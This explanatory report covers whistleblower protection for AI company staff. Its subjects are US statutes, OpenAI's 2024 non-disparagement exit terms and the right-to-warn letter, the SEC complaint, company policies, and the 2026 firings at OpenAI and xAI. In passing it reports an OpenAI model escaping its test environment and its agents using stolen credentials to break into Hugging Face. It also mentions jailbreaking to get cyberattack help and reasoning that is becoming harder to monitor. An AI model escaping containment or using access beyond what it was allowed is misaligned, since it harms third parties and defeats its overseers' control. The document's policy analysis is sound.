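# Whistleblower protections for AI company staff, and how governments and AI suppliers negotiate them

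## What whistleblower law protects, and why many AI warnings fall outside it

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower law forbids the employer to punish that person for the report. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it may be dismissal, demotion, lost pay or a threat of any of these. Legislators protect only certain reports, made by certain people to certain recipients. These reports are called protected disclosures, and a worker who suffers retaliation for making one has a legal claim against the employer.

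Staff at companies that build advanced AI models (developers, or AI suppliers, because they sell and license the models to governments and other customers) often learn of a model's dangerous abilities before anyone outside does. Much of what they might report breaks no law, as employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in the "right to warn" letter they signed in 2024. American whistleblower law developed one industry at a time, mostly to cover reports of lawbreaking, so it is poorly suited to their situation.

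### Five questions

Whether a statute helps a particular worker depends on which workers and concerns it covers, who may receive the report, how the worker proves retaliation, and what the worker can recover.

Whistleblower protections usually start with employees, but outside researchers, some of them unpaid, do a good deal of the safety testing of AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) worry that a developer can respond to an inconvenient finding by cutting off the tester's access. A law that covers only employees would not protect that tester.

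Whistleblower statutes usually protect reports of legal violations. A smaller group also covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which matters a great deal to AI staff because the danger doesn't have to involve a violation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, generally protects employees who reasonably and in good faith believed that a violation had occurred or could occur, even if they were mistaken.

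Whether the law protects a report can depend on who receives it. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports to a government agency or inside the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Going to the press is riskier. Protection for public disclosure has some precedent in the United States, although Ganz and Koch (2026) call it unprecedented in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) includes a 1980 law that protects school employees who tell the public about asbestos in their buildings. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* lists talking to the news media about an unsafe workplace as a protected activity, based on a 1982 court decision. Neither precedent covers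 warnings about a dangerous AI model.

A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case usually gets the old job back, lost wages and some compensation for other harm. Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, doubles the back pay. Whether workers can recover lost equity is especially important to AI staff because so much of their pay is company stock. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at the AI developer Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it equity. Existing statutes do not mention equity explicitly. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a worker recover it, and want legislators to remove the doubt. Foreign staff who are dismissed can also lose the visa they need to stay and fight the case, a loss that money does not replace.

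### At-will employment and the American patchwork

American private-sector workers have none of this protection by default. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025) explains that every state except Montana allows "at-will" employment, in which either side can end the job at any time for any reason that is not illegal. Workers with a signed contract or a union agreement, and public employees, may fall outside this rule. An AI company can therefore dismiss an engineer for giving a warning it dislikes, unless a specific law makes that reason illegal.

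Courts in many states let workers sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, suggests that an employee whose company fired them for disclosing a serious AI risk might win on that ground. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), most states accept only public policy that appears in their constitutions and statutes, while a minority also consider sources such as professional codes of ethics or broader notions of the public good. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore cannot easily predict how a court will rule.

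Federal employees have a general law. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act unanimously in 1989, and it protects most civilian staff of the executive branch, though not those of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation;
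- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

An employee's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, with the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Disagreement with a lawful policy decision does not qualify by itself. The employee's motive is irrelevant, as is whether the report was oral or the information had already been disclosed. The Act does not restrict who may receive the disclosure unless a law or secrecy order prohibits it.

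On paper, this would suit an AI safety researcher fairly well, but federal staff whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that a manager acted in reprisal for the disclosure. Ganz and Koch expect a similar problem for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, because an employer can argue that they were only doing their job and so never blew a whistle. The larger obstacle is that the Act covers government workers, while private companies build most of the models.

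Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers piecemeal. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower provisions, which tend to cover a particular industry or offense, such as railroads, food processing, money laundering or antitrust. OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint* lists 25 that the agency enforces, from the Clean Air Act to the Seaman's Protection Act, with filing deadlines of between 30 and 180 days. None of the 25 is about AI. Perhaps the most likely to help AI staff is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to the Enron accounting scandal, which protects employees of publicly traded companies. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the disclosure has to implicate securities fraud, shareholder fraud or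 a breach of securities regulations. An engineer who reports that the company lied to investors about a model's safety may therefore have a claim under the Act, but one who reports only that the model is unsafe does not.

State law fills some of the gap. The Institute for Law & AI considers California's section 1102.5 the most important existing statute because most frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, have their headquarters in the state. It covers private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, which is broad, but the report must still concern a violation.

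### Proving retaliation

OSHA will find retaliation only if the employee engaged in a protected activity, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took an adverse action, and the protected activity caused that action. Causation tends to be the hardest of these to prove, because employers seldom write down that they fired someone for a report. Congress has set different tests for causation in different statutes.

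Under the strictest causation test, "but-for" causation, the worker must show that the punishment would not have happened without the report. Under some older environmental laws, the test is whether the report was a "motivating" factor, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019). Sarbanes-Oxley and several other statutes use the contributing-factor test, which is more favorable to workers and has two steps.

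The worker must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report played some part in the punishment. Circumstantial evidence can be enough. The 2009 economic stimulus law, whose text the Congressional Research Service reprints, let workers show this link by proving that the responsible official knew of the disclosure, or that the punishment came soon enough afterward for a reasonable person to connect the two. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

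The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) shows that a case can depend on exactly what a whistleblower has to prove. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor advised him not to alienate the desk and later, despite a strong recent performance review, recommended removing him. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animus. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the case back. It held that Murray had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but did not have to show hostility. UBS had objected that innocent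 employers would end up liable. The Court answered that the second step of the legal test already protects them, because an employer is not liable if it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had made no report the same way.

Suppose an AI tester reports a hazard and is laid off a month later in a round of cuts. Under a but-for test, she has to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report. Under the contributing-factor test, her manager's knowledge of the report and the timing of the layoff may be enough to shift the burden to the company, which then has to prove that it would have laid her off anyway. This difference matters a lot because the company holds most of the evidence about how it chose whom to lay off.

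All of this assumes that a law protects the tester's disclosure. If none does, the company could admit that it fired her for what she reported and still win the case.

### Danger to workers and danger to the public

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects employees who complain about safety at work, but not those whose complaints are only about public safety. It covers employees of practically every private business in the United States, including AI companies, and protects complaints to a manager as well as to the government. OSHA's regulation *Complaints under or related to the Act* requires a complaint to be about hazards where people work, and excludes one "touching only upon general public safety and health."

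The agency's desk aid for investigators gives everyday examples, such as a leaking breakroom ceiling that makes the floor slippery or a welding area without protective equipment. The law also protects complaints about dangers to other employers' workers, but not about dangers to the public at large. A chemical manufacturer's toxicologist, for example, can complain that a hazardous product lacks the required information on its label, because workers at other firms will handle it. The procedure is also weak compared with later laws. The worker has 30 days to file, must meet the but-for test, and depends on the Secretary of Labor to bring any lawsuit.

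Section 11(c) therefore protects a technician who reports exposed high-voltage wiring in a data center. It does not protect a researcher who reports that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen, because the people in danger are outside the workplace. AI staff may occasionally need protection for reporting workplace hazards, but they usually need it for reporting dangers to the public.

### Dangers that break no law

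Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A developer's routine internal evaluation finds that its new model can, with some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), plan and execute cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Rivals have just released strong models. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, publicly misrepresents the test results, and goes ahead with the model. It then fires an employee who confidentially reported the results to an appropriate government agency.

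The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the employee, who works for a private company, and Section 11(c) does not apply because the hazard is not at the workplace. Sarbanes-Oxley might help if the company is publicly traded and the false statements amounted to a fraud on its shareholders. Section 1102.5 requires a violation of law. Bullock and Arnold write that an enterprising prosecutor might well find a broad criminal statute that fits after a disaster, but that the illegality is highly uncertain beforehand, and they doubt that the employee would have any recourse. In a starker version from the Institute for Law & AI, tests show that a model can help someone make bioweapons and the company simply deploys it. Without false statements, there may be no violation to report.

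The reasonable-belief standard protects employees who reasonably misjudge the facts or the law, but not the probably better-informed employees who understand that no law forbids what the company is doing. Employees who report a breach of the company's own rules may not be protected either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which is clearly a risk but may be legal.

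A real incident raised the same difficulty in 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear what would have happened to an employee who had seen this coming and warned a government body. The employee would have been reporting the risk of a break-in before one had happened.

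An employee who reveals confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law may face a trade-secret lawsuit, or even criminal charges, as well as dismissal. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The obvious fix is to protect reports of a substantial and specific danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees and staff of federal contractors already have a version of this protection. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that offers it, though Illinois has nearly the same wording. California's SB 53 now protects some AI staff who warn of catastrophic risks. Sources disagree about how well AI risks fit the phrase "substantial and specific danger". *Safety Features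 for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an employee may struggle to prove that a danger is "specific", because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have never read the standard as requiring a catastrophe.

Both points seem right, for different warnings. A test result showing that a particular model helps with a particular kind of attack seems specific enough. A general fear that the next generation of models will escape human control probably isn't, and Bullock and Arnold accept that warnings about highly speculative harms would remain unprotected. One proposal would go further and protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. But departing staff could then more easily take secrets to a competitor by presenting them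 as a warning, which is why proposals of this kind often limit protection to reports made inside the company or to the government.

### Where governments and suppliers bargain

Because the law leaves so much open, the terms on which AI staff can speak depend heavily on what governments and AI suppliers negotiate. They do this in four places. The first is legislation, where companies and their critics lobby lawmakers over whom and what a bill will cover. Several such bills are now before Congress. The second is codes of practice, which spell out how a company can meet a legal duty or a shared standard. Officials usually consult the companies on the wording. The third is voluntary accords, which are public promises not required by statute. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The fourth is purchasing contracts, where a government can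 make protection for the supplier's staff a condition of buying its AI, and the supplier can demand conditions of its own.

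## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. The terms became public after one departing employee refused to sign. Within two months, staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter asking for a "right to warn", and whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The affair later helped prompt a bill in Congress and changed what some AI companies promise their staff.

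### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units, which vested over time. The agreements granting these units had a condition about leaving. In the letter confirming an employee's resignation, OpenAI (2024) pointed to it: anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so new hires had little reason to worry about the condition. The document that OpenAI gave them when they left went much further, and it lapsed if they did not sign within seven days. Its main terms were:

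- The employee kept the vested units and received nothing else in return.
- The employee would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This is a non-disparagement clause. It had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- The employee would keep the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family.
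- The employee gave up existing legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

Companies often offer departing employees additional money, as severance pay, in exchange for silence, whereas OpenAI offered to let them keep vested equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

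An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that are already public, so it can silence a safety researcher who does not intend to reveal anything confidential. In August 2024, two former employees told California's leaders in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Under the release, a former employee who made such statements could have put their equity at risk even if the statements were true.

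That employee might have replied that a sober warning about safety is not "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation. But the release sent disputes to private arbitration, where the two sides shared the costs and the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees. Bullock and Arnold think attempts to enforce terms like these against genuine whistleblowers might well fail, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage people. Even a small chance of losing would probably deter someone with most of their family's savings at stake.

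### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting for its governance and safety teams. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reconstructs what followed. On May 11, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had not signed OpenAI's exit agreement and said that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so he was not completely free to speak.

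Everyone who signed had also promised to keep the agreement secret, which helps explain why outsiders heard about it from someone who hadn't signed. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which Altman apologized for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

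Others soon disputed that. Vox published incorporation documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and reported that senior leaders had approved the provisions for taking back equity. The signature does not prove that Altman had read the relevant clause. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov, who now works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made the accusation in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

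On May 23 OpenAI told former employees in a memo, quoted in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove such clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the units he had expected to lose.

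Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The number is hard to check. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though most people who get such a letter probably don't announce it. In June 2024 William Saunders, another former employee, complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it might bar critics from ever selling their equity units. Such a bar would make the equity worth much less to them.

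Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since June 1, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms.

### The four requests

On June 4, 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four then at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

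The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and where their safeguards are weak, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They said this leaves employees as one of the few checks on the companies, while broad confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Saunders, one of the signatories, gives examples of what each principle would mean in practice in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

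1. **No ban on criticism.** Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity.
2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former employees could raise concerns, with verifiable anonymity, with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization. Saunders wants all of them to receive a report at the same time. His example of a bad process is a hotline to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep the matter quiet.
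3. **Open criticism.** Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much wider category of confidential information, which can include any internal conversation.
4. **Protection for going public as a last resort.** Companies would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Until then, employees should be free to go to the public.

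The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee with the grievance would be the first to decide whether the company's process had failed. Saunders imagines a company that promises an answer within 30 days and does not give one, after which the employee talks to a reporter and reveals as little as possible. What should happen is clear in that case, but less clear if the company answers on time and the employee finds the answer unconvincing, which seems likely to be more common. Saunders concedes that the principles are not precise enough to serve as law. They also go well beyond existing American statutes, which rarely protect disclosures to the press.

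OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its statement did not address the four requests, but its spokesperson mentioned an anonymous hotline, open since April, and a new safety committee. Google did not respond to reporters.

### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers filed their formal complaint with the SEC in June 2024 and followed it on July 1 with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, asking the SEC to enforce Rule 21F-17(a). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* says the letter represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. The rule, in force since 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids "any action to impede" someone who wants to tell the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. Using a confidentiality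 agreement to keep that person quiet, or threatening to use one, counts as such an action.

The whistleblowers alleged four kinds of violation. They said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the agreements were themselves secret and required employees to give up the money that Congress offers people whose reports lead to successful cases.

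OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The 2024 release partly supports this claim. One paragraph states that nothing in the document prevents an employee from giving information to any state or federal agency. However, the release also kept in full force the confidentiality agreements employees had signed on joining, and it required employees to waive any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf.

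A recent case suggests that such a waiver can break the rule by itself. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) concerned separation agreements signed by about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer. The agreements expressly allowed them to file charges with the SEC but required them to give up any award. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or an employee had stayed silent because of it. It still found a violation, because employees had to forgo possible awards to get their severance pay. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings and paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement.

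By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not have answered the complaint just by showing that it never took back anyone's equity. Being a private company would not have helped either, because the SEC (2023) had already charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology firm, over a similar waiver. OpenAI does have one possible defense, which is that another paragraph of its release describes the waiver as covering money "from OpenAI", whereas the SEC pays whistleblower awards itself. That argument would be weaker for Foot Locker's wording.

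AIWI has found no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint. In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI that August how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed them to. Five other senators had written to the company in July. The SEC has also become less active in enforcing this rule. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025.

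Even a successful complaint would have done little to protect most AI safety warnings, because the rule, much like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covers only reports of possible securities violations.

### What company policies now promise

In October 2024, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, and said it had long had such a policy. Staff can report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports at any hour. The company revised the policy in January 2026, and it now covers AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and describes how the company handles each. In its public summary, OpenAI prohibits retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California attorney general.

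Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three reporting channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. An employee has described the anonymous channel as an outside platform with a public link, which people could still use after leaving the company. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, Anthropic said that it also protects reports made outside the company. But AIWI could not tell from the whistleblowing policy how far it covered research partners and the extended workforce. The policy's section on protected activity concerns internal reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling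 Policy, so it might not protect someone who reports a danger that the scaling policy doesn't mention.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, so outsiders cannot compare their terms on anonymity, retaliation or former staff with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why it kept its policy private, it answered that the policy applies only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to join xAI, or whether they can still report something after leaving, would also want to know what the policy says.

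The institute also scores companies out of ten on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to blow the whistle on safety. According to AIWI, in the edition current in January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing on safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means the company has not publicly disclosed any such protection, so its actual contracts could be better or worse than the score suggests. The survey behind the grades is also limited because companies describe their own policies and can decline to answer. The table of answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) has columns for OpenAI, xAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta.

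AIWI has examined OpenAI's policy in more depth. With a group of experts, it evaluated the 2024 text, sent its findings to the company's leadership, and checked the 2026 revision against them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though few competitors have published anything to compare it with. AIWI still sees serious problems. The policy does not clearly separate investigators from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. It also gives no assurance that OpenAI won't use attorney-client privilege to keep the results of an investigation out of court.

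Since July 2025 AIWI has campaigned, with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. By AIWI's count, four of the six major companies have not done so. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company employees do not know, understand or trust the policies that apply to them. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

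### How far a policy binds the company

A promise not to retaliate protects employees only as far as they can enforce it. AIWI warns that OpenAI's promise may be voluntary, and Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will. The company can also rewrite the policy. An employee fired for a report that no statute protects could argue that the policy had become an implied term of her employment, but a court or arbitrator would have to accept that argument before considering why she was fired. Anthropic states that it considers internal reports of scaling-policy violations legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI does not know which law the company has in mind. A company cannot create a statutory right by declaring that it exists, though the statement could embarrass Anthropic if it argued the opposite in court.

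The letters that released former OpenAI employees are probably stronger than these policies, because the company addressed them to specific people and gave up specific rights. But the letters don't protect anyone who joins later. As Bullock and Arnold note, OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, so any AI company could still propose the same terms.

The companies argue that staff can raise most problems safely inside the company. In its policy, OpenAI describes open communication as essential to its mission and asks employees to begin with "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible". Anthropic likewise says its channels let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. There are good practical reasons to raise problems internally, since colleagues already have the technical context and may be able to fix a fault the same day, and no trade secret has to leave the company.

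Saunders thinks that "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation", because a corporation's leaders have a reason to play down problems that embarrass them. The exit agreements are a fair test of this view, although OpenAI's hotline was only weeks old when they became public. If Altman did not know about the threat to vested equity, then no one at the company had told the person best placed to end it, and if he did know, an internal report would have told him nothing new. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the Vox article.

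## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Three disputes over why OpenAI and xAI dismissed staff became public in 2026. In January, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a product. In June, a former xAI engineer sued over his dismissal in September 2025. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. OpenAI says that all four people it fired had committed misconduct. The xAI engineer says that his supervisor kept changing the reason for firing him.

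### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their jobs at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. He also studied why the newest models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, had become harder to monitor. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that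 a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it.

OpenAI announced on October 1 that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged recipient was an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

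OpenAI has given few details since. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it did involve that work.

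The researchers say they heard three different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without examples, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. She says she then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

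On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI making its models harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies, but that those policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

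In the letter, the three ask OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its models, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They do not ask for their jobs back. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

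Nobody disputes that OpenAI invited METR in or that Korbak's job included talking to it. Wang accepts that she opened the executive's email. The parties dispute what Korbak and Balesni shared, whether they had permission to share it, whether Wang's mistake was innocent, and whether any of this was the real reason for the dismissals.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an independent evaluator. A company can sincerely want outside auditors and still fire an employee who gives them material he was told to withhold, though the timing looks bad. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR.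 It may want to stay out of the argument because it needs AI companies to give it access.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim joined xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. That December the company promoted him to lead its research tools. Most of what is publicly known about his dismissal comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), in which his lawyers set out only his side. They allege that he gave these warnings:

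- **December 2024:** After xAI released Grok's image generator, Kim complained that safety had too few resources. He told his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks.
- **January 2025:** He warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or bioweapons.
- **July 2025:** He proposed stronger tests for biological risks, and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. That month Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time.
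- **August 2025:** He sent the legal department a written report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. Ba received a copy.
- **September 12, 2025:** He updated Elon Musk, xAI's founder, on the project.

Kim planned to present the work to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday, September 15, Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and reported that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing. Kim's lawyers say Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba did not, and they quote Ba as saying that "AI safety is useless".

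Hendrycks could be Kim's most important witness, but xAI may question his impartiality because he directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president in June 2026.

Kim makes five claims. Two are for retaliation, under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of California's Labor Code. The others are for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the implied promise of good faith in his employment contract. In the good-faith claim, Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, though his lawyers do not say how much he lost. Kim had to stay at xAI to earn that equity, unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked losing equity he had already earned at OpenAI. Kim will probably recover his equity only if he shows that xAI had no right to fire him as it did.

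The equity could be worth a great deal. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Kim sued on June 9, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, the largest in history. He named SpaceX as a defendant because, his lawyers say, it took on xAI's liabilities.

Neither company immediately responded to questions about the suit, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling or settlement as of early December 2026, so apparently no court has tested Kim's account.

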